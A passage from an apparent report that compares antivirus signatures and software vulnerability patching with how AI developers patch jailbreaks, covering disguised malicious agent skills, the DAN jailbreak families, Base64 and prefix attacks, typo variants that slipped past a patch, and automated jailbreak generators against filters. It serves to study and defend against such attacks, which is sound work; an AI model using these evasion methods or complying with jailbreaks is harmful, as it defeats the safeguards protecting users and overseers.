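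Replacing hand-written rules with machine learning did not remove the problem. In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber got most of the malware they tested past a machine learning scanner made by Cylance by adding text from a popular computer game to the files. The scanner examined files before they ran, so it was judging what they looked like rather than what they did. The same addition worked on many different malicious files, much as a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. The scanner had apparently learned to treat some features of harmless programs as evidence that any file containing them was safe.

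### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

The shift from appearance to behaviour began again in 2026 with add-ons for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software. An add-on called a skill contains written instructions for the agent and often scripts. Anyone can publish one, and a single online marketplace had more than 40,000 within months of the format's introduction in late 2025. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that placed over 300 malicious skills on one marketplace to steal passwords and other secrets.

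Most skill scanners check a skill's files before installation. Some use fixed text patterns or YARA rules, a common format for malware signatures, and others use a language model to assess the files. Ji and colleagues used two methods to disguise 1,613 malicious skills and tested them on eight scanners. One method rewrites or moves the suspicious parts, and the other packs the whole skill into a form that the agent unpacks at runtime. Packing got more than 90% of the skills past every scanner that had previously flagged them.

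The researchers also built a detector, SkillDetonate, that runs a skill in a sandbox and tracks sensitive data. It gives the agent a marker in place of each real secret and checks whether data from the protected file reaches an unapproved address. It also flags changes to files outside the places where the skill may write. If the skill unpacks new instructions while running, the agent carries those out too.

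The detection rates in the table are for 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces. The column for harmless skills comes from a separate test set and averages over ordinary and disguised versions.

| Detector | Original | Rewritten | Packed | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 21 seconds |
| Language model asked for a verdict | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 38 seconds |
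| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did best on undisguised skills and was seven times faster than SkillDetonate, but its detection rate fell by nearly 90% when skills were disguised. Most of the false positives from Cisco's scanner and the language model were harmless packed skills, because both tended to treat packing itself as suspicious.

The rewriting method targeted Cisco's scanner, so the fall to 10.1% shows the effect of an adaptive attack. Neither disguise targeted SkillDetonate, so its steady results do not show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it. It already had the same kind of weakness as sandboxes in 2014. Most of the malicious skills it missed left no behaviour to detect, because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out.

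### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's computers produce 1,000,000 events a day, such as a program starting or connecting to the internet, and 10 are malicious. The detector catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless events, or about 1,000.

About 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events, or 0.1%, trigger alerts. The company's analysts therefore receive about 1,010 alerts, of which 10, or about 1%, are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, they need about 168 hours, a full working day for 21 people.

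In general, if there are M malicious events and H harmless ones, and the detector flags a share d of the malicious events and a share f of the harmless ones, then:

share of alerts that are real = dM / (dM + fH)

Improving d hardly helps in this example. If the detector catches five of the 10 attacks, about 0.5% of its alerts are real, and if it catches all 10, about 1% are. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events.

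A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events that reach it, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the 1,000 false alarms become 10. But the mistakes usually overlap. A tool that lets a company's technicians control other people's computers looks suspicious to almost any detector, because attackers want to do the same thing.

On a marketplace with 40,000 skills, 300 of them malicious, a detection rate of 87% would catch 261. SkillDetonate's 2% false positive rate would also flag 794 harmless skills, so about three out of four alerts would be false. This may be acceptable if staff can check each new skill once before publishing it, but not if the detector automatically bans the developer of any skill it flags.

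### Two updates that disabled customers' computers

False positives do the most damage when a defence acts on them automatically. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee issued an update with a faulty signature that identified svchost.exe, a harmless part of Windows, as a virus on computers running a common version of Windows XP. Windows needs this file to run many basic services, so affected computers lost their network connection or kept restarting. McAfee withdrew the update the same day, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

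On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers of Falcon, its continuous monitoring program, new content for detecting a type of malicious behaviour. The content required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, Microsoft estimated, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

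McAfee's update wrongly flagged a harmless file as malicious, while CrowdStrike's crashed the computer before Falcon could classify anything. Both companies sent new detection content to a very large number of customers before testing it on enough real machines. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program itself, but its rapid detection updates bypassed that control. The company later began releasing these updates in stages.

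These companies took the risk because faster updates protect more customers. Microsoft reported in 2017 that new malware needed an average of four hours to achieve its aim. Testing every update for a day will therefore protect many customers too late, but sending it to everyone immediately leaves no chance to notice a mistake on the first thousand machines before it reaches the rest.

### What signatures still do

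Signatures remain in use because they are fast and rarely wrong when they match a file. In a system that handles millions of files, these qualities matter as much as the detection rate. A scanner can use signatures to remove common malware first, then run slower methods on the remaining files. Cisco's result on undisguised skills suggests that signatures are useful even against a new kind of malware, provided that another method examines the files they don't match.

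A signature match also shows which malware is present. Verizon notes that some products that catch malware by its behaviour cannot always classify it precisely. An analyst who knows the malware's family can look up what it usually steals and how to remove it. Once a company discovers an intrusion, it can write a signature for the malware involved and search its other computers for copies, including ones that are not running.

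If jailbreak patching follows the same course, developers will keep simple filters for known jailbreaks and add defences based on effects, such as what an answer would enable someone to do or how someone uses an account over time. How strict those defences are will depend largely on false positives. If a chatbot receives 100 million harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them will block 100,000 a day.

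## 1988 to 2026: how software vulnerabilities are reported, patched and found again

Antivirus products don't fix the flaws in a computer's software. Usually only the vendor can do that, and it often learns of a flaw from an outsider. The outsider has to know whom to tell, and the vendor needs time to write a patch before attackers find out about the flaw.

In November 1988 the Morris worm spread through thousands of computers on the early internet, partly by exploiting flaws in common Unix programs. No central office collected reports or sent out warnings. Within weeks the US Defense Department funded one at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it has since accepted vulnerability reports, brokered fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories once the fixes were out.

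### From discovery to installation

Suppose a customer of the online shop discovers that she can open strangers' orders. She reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the shop's software. They agree to an embargo, during which neither discusses the flaw publicly while the company writes and tests a patch. The company then releases the patch with an advisory listing the affected versions, and every shop that uses the software has to install it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

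Coordination is harder when several vendors' products contain the same flaw. If one vendor releases its patch early, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it against the other vendors' customers. CERT/CC therefore tries to get all the vendors to release their patches together.

A vendor could also use an embargo to put off patching indefinitely. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a limit of 45 days, after which it normally publishes whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a team at Google that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, has given vendors 90 days to release a patch since it started in 2014. Since 2021, when a vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero has held back the technical details for 30 days after the patch so that customers have time to install it.

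A deadline puts no pressure on the vendor if the finder has promised never to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that embargoes used to last a few months, but that companies that pay for reports increasingly require confidentiality agreements. They also warn that vendors may drive researchers to publish on their own by threatening them or breaking promises, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

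In October 2003 Microsoft began issuing most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month so that its customers' technicians could plan for them. A finished patch may therefore wait several weeks, although Microsoft releases some urgent ones early.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues define six dates in the life of a vulnerability: its first appearance in released software, its discovery, its first exploitation, its disclosure, the release of a patch and the installation of that patch. A vendor may never learn when attackers discovered a flaw or first used it. The installation date also differs between machines, so the same flaw can be gone within a day at one company and remain for years at another.

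### Scoring a vulnerability

A large company may have hundreds of patches waiting and must decide which to install first. Companies usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. In 2026 some AI companies drew up a similar scale for jailbreaks.

The table shows the six main inputs of CVSS version 2, applied to the flaw in the online shop. The top three rows measure how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the others measure the damage.

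| Input | Online shop | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Internet connection | 1.0 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | 0.71 |
| Logins required | None | 0.704 |
| Loss of confidentiality | Partial | 0.275 |
| Unauthorised changes to data | None | 0 |
| Interruption of service | None | 0 |

The system combines the values like this:

ease = 20 × 1.0 × 0.71 × 0.704 ≈ 10.0

damage = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − 0.275) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)) ≈ 2.9

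score = (0.6 × damage + 0.4 × ease − 1.5) × 1.176 ≈ 5.0

If the flaw gave an attacker complete control of the shop's server, each of the three damage values would be 0.66 and the score would be 10.0. Later versions of CVSS use other formulas and more inputs, such as whether the victim must first do something, like open a file.

This basic score does not change with time or circumstances. It is 5.0 whether the shop sells socks or pregnancy tests, and it stays at 5.0 when criminals start using the flaw. A company that patches strictly in order of score may therefore fix a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit before one that attackers are already using.

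### What a patch tells attackers

Anyone who compares the online shop's program before and after the patch can see the added check and infer that unpatched shops will show orders to anybody.

By 2008, many security researchers were busy around the second Tuesday of every month comparing patched and unpatched versions of programs by hand, according to Dale Peterson (2008). That year, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their software identified checks that a patch had added, then searched for an input that would fail one of them, since the unpatched program would probably mishandle that input.

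The researchers tried this on five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes. The fastest took less than 30 seconds. For some of the vulnerabilities, they knew of no previously published exploit. But the method works only on flaws that the vendor fixes by adding a check. If a patch instead gives the program more space for an overlong input, there is no new check for the method to find.

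Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called Brumley and colleagues' paper overstated. The paper's definition of an exploit included any input that broke a safety rule, even if it only crashed the program, and Errata Security pointed out that a working attack takes many more steps. The criticism of the word "exploit" is fair, but an attacker who knows where a program fails and which input triggers the failure has less left to do.

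The speed matters because customers do not all receive a patch at once. Brumley and colleagues cite a measurement that 80% of the computers using Windows Update checked for a new patch within about 24 hours. Of 100 million computers, 20 million would still be without it a day later, and an attacker needs only one early copy to start work. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after its faulty update of 2024. When an update is a security patch, a staged release gives attackers more time to use what they learn from the first stage.

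Many machines stay unpatched for much longer than a day. In March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that the WannaCry worm later used. Two months after the patch, the worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed it. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a government advisory saying that attackers have the most success with a vulnerability in the two years after its disclosure. Its usefulness to them then declines as people patch or replace their systems.

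### Whether finding flaws uses them up

A patch protects the machines that install it from the flaw it fixes. It is less obvious that years of patching leave a program with noticeably fewer flaws, because nobody knows how many it started with.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that looking for flaws was worthwhile. When a flaw is published, attackers who had not known about it begin to use it on unpatched machines. Rescorla cites an earlier finding that the total number of attacks on a flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure, so the total after four months is about twice the total after one. If the finder had kept quiet, these attacks would not have happened unless someone else had found the same flaw.

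Let p be the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Let C(private) be the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know of it, and C(public) the cost of attacks after publication. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if:

p × (C(private) + C(public)) > C(public)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the public attacks would cost $100,000 and the private ones $25,000. Publishing then costs $100,000 for certain, while silence has an expected cost of $125,000 times p, so publishing is better only if p is above 80%.

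To estimate p, Rescorla looked at how often people found new flaws as a program aged. If the supply of flaws is limited, discoveries should become rarer over time, and a flaw that one person finds is likely to be found again soon. A steady rate of discovery would mean that the supply is practically endless and that two people will rarely find the same flaw.

He used a public database of vulnerabilities to track the discovery of flaws in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery. When he instead grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The rate did fall when he combined all 1,391 flaws, but his limited study period exaggerated the decline. Even with that exaggeration, finding half the flaws would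 take years (the paper gives two and a half in one place and three and a half in another).

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The database's records of when flaws had entered programs were also poor. He argued mainly against the routine publication of more vulnerabilities of known kinds, and exempted research into new kinds.

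Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered him with better data on a single system, OpenBSD. It is a free operating system whose developers have long given priority to security, and every change to its code is public. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through the code to find when each one entered it and when the developers fixed it. The study covered seven and a half years and 15 versions.

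Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the intervals between reports estimated that the rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

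So the supply did shrink, though slowly. Half of the old flaws found during the study had survived at least 2.6 years after the first version's release. The decline may look steeper than it was because Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one if people found them within a few days of each other. They also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline might reflect a loss of interest.

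Shi and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both programs became more secure over time, but newly written code was not necessarily safer than old code had been when it was new. In the earlier study, too, some of the highest rates of vulnerability were in code that OpenBSD's developers had added later. Patching seems to make a program safer if most of its code stays the same for years and people keep examining it, because new code brings new flaws.

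### How often two people find the same flaw

Public databases leave out flaws that their finders keep secret. Such a flaw is a zero-day vulnerability until the vendor releases a patch. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data on more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. According to The Intercept (2017), the data came from a company that the researchers identify only as "Busby".

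An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted at most 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly. Once someone had found a usable flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. For a government with 100 flaws, that is about six a year. If that is right, Rescorla's p is low, and a particular attacker does not already have most of the flaws that researchers report.

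Other estimates differ. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, had seen an average life closer to one year and a maximum of three. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) points out that the measured rate of rediscovery depends heavily on the time period chosen. Herr, Schneier and Morris, also in 2017, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other software and found that 15% to 20% had two or more independent discoverers within a year.

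Part of the difference may come from the choice of flaws. A company that profits from secret flaws has reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, whereas the flaws people report to vendors include many that are easy to find. The low figure may therefore apply better to a government's stockpile than to vulnerabilities in general.

### Fixes that leave the cause in place

Some vulnerabilities that look new are versions of old ones that a patch did not fully remove. Suppose the patch for the online shop adds its check only to the page that displays an order. The page that prints invoices uses the same order numbers and has no check. The reported trick no longer works, but anyone can still read strangers' orders by requesting their invoices. A more thorough patch would put the check in the part of the program that fetches orders from the database, so that no page could skip it.

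Microsoft made a narrow repair of this sort to a Windows printing component in June 2020. The flaw let an attacker choose which memory addresses Windows used. The patch made the component accept distances from a fixed starting point instead of addresses, but an attacker could choose the distances and reach the same places in memory. Project Zero reported the problem in September and published it in December, when its 90-day deadline passed. Microsoft released another patch in January 2021.

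Later changes to the code can also undo a good fix. WebKit's developers fixed a flaw in the software behind Apple's Safari browser in 2013, then accidentally reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by early 2022. Automatically testing every new version against the old exploit might have caught the mistake.

Project Zero has counted how many of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected in use by attackers were related to earlier ones. In 2020, six of 24 (25%) were closely related to already public vulnerabilities. In 2022, 17 of 41 (41%) were variants of earlier vulnerabilities. At least nine of the first 18 that year were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those nine were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021.

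These totals are small and include only attacks that someone noticed. Defenders may notice variants more often because they already know where to look. But the counts show that some attackers returned to places where they had succeeded before, and that patches had not always closed the other routes to the same flaw.

Vendors are tempted to write narrow patches. The report usually comes with an example of the attack, and once that example stops working, the flaw looks fixed. A small change is also quicker to test and less likely to break something else, which matters to a vendor with 90 days to release a fix. The thorough patch for the online shop changes how every page fetches orders, including pages the shop's own staff need.

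### Removing a whole class of flaws

About 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year are memory-safety errors, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025). For example, a program might reserve space for 100 numbers and then mistakenly write a 101st. In the older languages C and C++, the extra number can overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who controls the extra number may be able to change how the program behaves, and sometimes to take over the computer.

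Programmers have tried for decades to contain these errors without giving up C and C++. They have added tools that detect overwriting and made it harder to predict where a program stores things. Such measures can stop particular kinds of attack. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* credits a defence called MiraclePtr with preventing attackers from exploiting one kind of memory error in Chrome, in which a program keeps using memory it has given up. But Williams-King and colleagues write that no effective defence has withstood further scrutiny by attackers.

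A memory-safe language such as Rust, Go or Python prevents the error. If a program tries to use the 101st item in a list of 100, it stops or reports an error instead of reading or overwriting the data next to the list. Rust rejects many unsafe programs before they run. Programmers can still mark a passage as "unsafe" to do something the rules otherwise forbid, and the mark shows reviewers which passages need the closest attention.

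Google has tested this on a large scale with Android, its phone operating system. Its programmers began to write most new code in memory-safe languages instead of rewriting the old code. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The yearly number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

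This worked even though millions of lines of old code remained. Google's explanation, which resembles the finding on OpenBSD, is that flaws in unchanged code become rarer as people find and fix them, and that most memory-safety errors are in new or recently changed code. Patching gradually reduced the errors in the old code, while the new languages stopped programmers from adding more of the same kind. Google was also improving Android's other defences during these years, so the languages may not account for all of the improvement.

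Rust would not have prevented the online shop's flaw, because a missing permission check has nothing to do with memory. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, can cover more kinds of error but takes enormous effort. Careful engineering is also expensive. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to keep it to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four in all. They give a rate of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines for ordinary professional software, which would mean 6,000 to 20,000 bugs in a program of that size. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, but a single vulnerability may be enough for an attacker.

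### Faster attacks and automated discovery

By 2026 attackers often had an exploit before customers had a patch. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, counted 884 that attackers were first known to have used in 2025, about 29% of them on or before the day of publication. A company that installs patches once a month is too late to stop many of these attacks, but the patches still protect it from later ones.

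AI systems have made it cheaper to search for flaws. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had discovered or planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully examined operating systems in the world. People had missed the flaw throughout the period that Shi and colleagues studied. A fall in the number of reports can mean either that few flaws are left or that people have already found the ones their methods are good at finding.

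More discoveries also mean more work for the people who check them. The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after receiving many worthless ones written with AI. Yet a few months earlier, they had made about 50 fixes thanks to a researcher who used AI tools well. Automated discovery helps a project only if someone can tell real flaws from false reports and write the patches.

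Automated discovery could make individual patches more valuable than the 5.7% figure suggests. If attackers and defenders search with similar models, they may find the same flaws more often, and a defender who searches first could patch flaws that attackers were about to find. The same models can also help attackers study patches, so vendors have less time to get each patch installed.

If jailbreak patching resembles software patching, blocking only the reported prompt will leave variants that still work, and some later jailbreaks will be modified versions of patched ones. Removing the cause of a whole class of jailbreaks should do more than fixing many of them one at a time. It is harder to say what the equivalent of a memory-safe language would be. Williams-King and colleagues trace memory attacks to programs that fail to separate user data from their own instructions, and a language model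 receives both as one piece of text.

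## 2022 to 2024: jailbreaks repaired one at a time

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that got past its refusals. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told the chatbot to play a character who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. When a version stopped working, people altered it and posted it again.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared by December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, most of them labeled as such by users. Most of the people who posted them were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one, while 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. One Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to GPT-4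 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families, which they call communities, by counting how many characters they would have to change to turn one prompt into another. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and involved only two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. The researchers suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked and wrote variants of them, while the rest soon disappeared.

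The DAN family of jailbreaks first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums about a month later, and the family stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching it. Another family combined role play with several other tricks, and its prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for DAN. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. People may have added text to get past each repair, but three months of data are limited evidence for this.

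Some users tried to hide their jailbreaks from OpenAI. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to repost its prompts in public, and the prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Like a zero-day vulnerability, a jailbreak can last longer if the developer doesn't know about it.

### A repair that recognised the prompt

Shen and colleagues also tested known jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade the model to answer. The table gives the share of attempts that got an answer.

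| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the forbidden topics included legal and financial advice, which it often gave anyway. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

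By November, adding a known jailbreak prompt to a question made the model less likely to answer it. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had introduced an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The model treated plain questions much as before, so the safeguard seems to have detected the text around the question rather than the question itself.

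Small changes to that text got past the repair. Random typos in 5% of the words in the best jailbreak raised its success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and typos in 10% raised it to 85.7%. The average across all the prompts rose less, to 38.8% at most. The repair had also missed three prompts from the smaller families, which still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

OpenAI has long since replaced these models, and developers have added classifiers trained on generated variants, but people still find new wordings. In 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry.

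### Two causes of failed refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train language models.

Wei and colleagues call one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a model to produce likely continuations of text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can bring these aims into conflict by adding a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't follow while also refusing. For example, they told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 then answered 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting.

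A developer can train the model to refuse despite this instruction, but the model will still tend to follow others, because following instructions makes it useful. An attacker can therefore look for another instruction that conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues argue that making the model larger won't solve this, since the conflict comes from what the developer trains it to do.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model may understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered. The model learns language from an enormous and varied collection of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. When Wei and colleagues wrote their requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't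 make sense of the encoding.

A developer can add Base64-encoded requests to the refusal training, but there are many other encodings, languages and formats. A more capable model will also understand some that its predecessor didn't, so the next version may have gaps that nobody could have found in the last one.

Attackers can also combine techniques. Ten techniques can be used alone or together in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 ways, and only ten of these use a single technique. A model that has learned to resist each technique separately may still fail against some of the other 1,013, although many of them would garble the request. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the strongest attacks were combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents its own combined attacks as evidence of mismatched generalisation.

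Wei and colleagues believe that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3, which it released in April 2023, to refuse harmful role play. One popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude. This was a broader repair than blocking the wording of DAN, but Claude also refused a harmless request that came with a role-play prompt. The repair did little against other kinds of attack. The most successful combination of attacks worked on 84% of requests to Claude, and at least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

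Wei and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a successful jailbreak, even if the information was wrong.

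### Filters that resemble signatures

Several defences from these years check prompts for features of known attacks or forbidden topics, much as a scanner checks files for signatures.

**Keyword rules** match words or phrases. Tshimula, Ndona and colleagues propose them as one layer of defence in *Preventing Jailbreak Prompts as Malicious Tools for Cybercriminals* (2024), but warn that people may use scientific terms or euphemisms instead. Synonyms, misspellings and translations can also get past these rules. If the theatre's chatbot blocks questions containing "murderer", a visitor can ask about the "culprit".

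**Similarity filters** compare a prompt with a store of known attacks. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Tshimula and colleagues describe a defence of this type called Prompt-G. If the filter scales every list to length 1, it can measure the similarity of two texts by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

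similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the theatre has stored the request for a speech thanking the actor who plays the murderer as (0.8, 0.6). The table compares three new requests with that one, using invented figures.

| New request | Numbers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The same speech in other words | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
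| A speech for the lighting designer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| A crossword clue whose answer is the murderer | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

A filter that blocks everything scoring above 0.95 catches the paraphrase, which a keyword rule might miss. The crossword clue gets through because it reveals the murderer in a new way. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also block the harmless speech for the lighting designer. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem in real prompts. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary requests for role-playing games and stories, so it is hard to block the jailbreaks without also blocking the ordinary requests.

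**Perplexity filters** look for improbable text. Some automated attacks add a string of apparently random characters to a request, which few people would write. A language model estimates the probability p of each token given the tokens before it, and the filter calculates the perplexity of a text with N tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/10, 1/5, 1/20 and 1/10, their product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10. If each has a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity is 10,000. A filter can easily tell these apart, but it doesn't check whether the text is harmful, so a jailbreak in fluent English gets through. Tshimula and colleagues cite AutoDAN, a 2023 program that generates fluent jailbreaks to get past such filters.

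### Eight defences compared

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak attacks on eight models with 160 forbidden questions in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, also known as JailbreakRadar. They then added eight defences, first separately and then all together. Self-Reminder tells the model to answer responsibly, and Erase deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains. OpenAI's Moderation tool and Meta's three versions of Llama-Guard look for harmful content, while Meta's Prompt-Guard, a small classifier, looks for jailbreak prompts.

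The table gives average attack success rates for four of the attacks. MasterKey rewrites a jailbreak that people have shared, and GPTFuzz makes random changes to such jailbreaks. PAIR uses one language model to write new jailbreaks and another to score the results. The fourth attack translates the question into Zulu.

| Defence | MasterKey | GPTFuzz | Zulu | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 55% | 28% | 61% |
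| Self-Reminder | 46% | 49% | 23% | 53% |
| Erase | 0% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| Moderation | 52% | 47% | 28% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 52% | 55% | 4% | 60% |
| Prompt-Guard | 0% | 1% | 27% | 53% |
| Llama-Guard | 26% | 39% | 28% | 44% |
| Llama-Guard-2 | 27% | 30% | 27% | 35% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 25% | 18% | 22% | 32% |
| All eight | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

Prompt-Guard stopped almost every attack that started from a shared jailbreak but did little against PAIR. Chu and colleagues attribute this to similar patterns in prompts derived from the same originals. Like a good antivirus signature, Prompt-Guard recognised altered copies of known attacks but missed most new ones. With all eight defences in place, PAIR still succeeded 17% of the time, and an attack that splits a question into innocent-looking parts succeeded 34% of the time.

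The perplexity filter stopped most of the Zulu prompts, but it would presumably also block many harmless questions in Zulu, which has millions of speakers. The comparison measured only how well the defences stopped attacks, so it does not show how many ordinary requests they would block, separately or together.

Success rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The Zulu attack worked 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but no more than 21% on any of the other six models, which probably understood Zulu less well. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation. The models answered about 41% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, so not every success in the table is due to the attack.

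### Programs that write the variants

By 2024, attackers no longer had to reword jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 and 2024, researchers published many programs that could generate variants automatically, including most of the attacks that Chu and colleagues tested. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people wrote jailbreaks, then used the findings to build a prototype that generated them.

These programs resemble the mutation engines of the 1990s, which virus writers could use without knowing how to write their own. But a mutation engine's programmer had to supply the substitutions, while a language model can already paraphrase. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reword jailbreak prompts, it refused less than 1% of the time.

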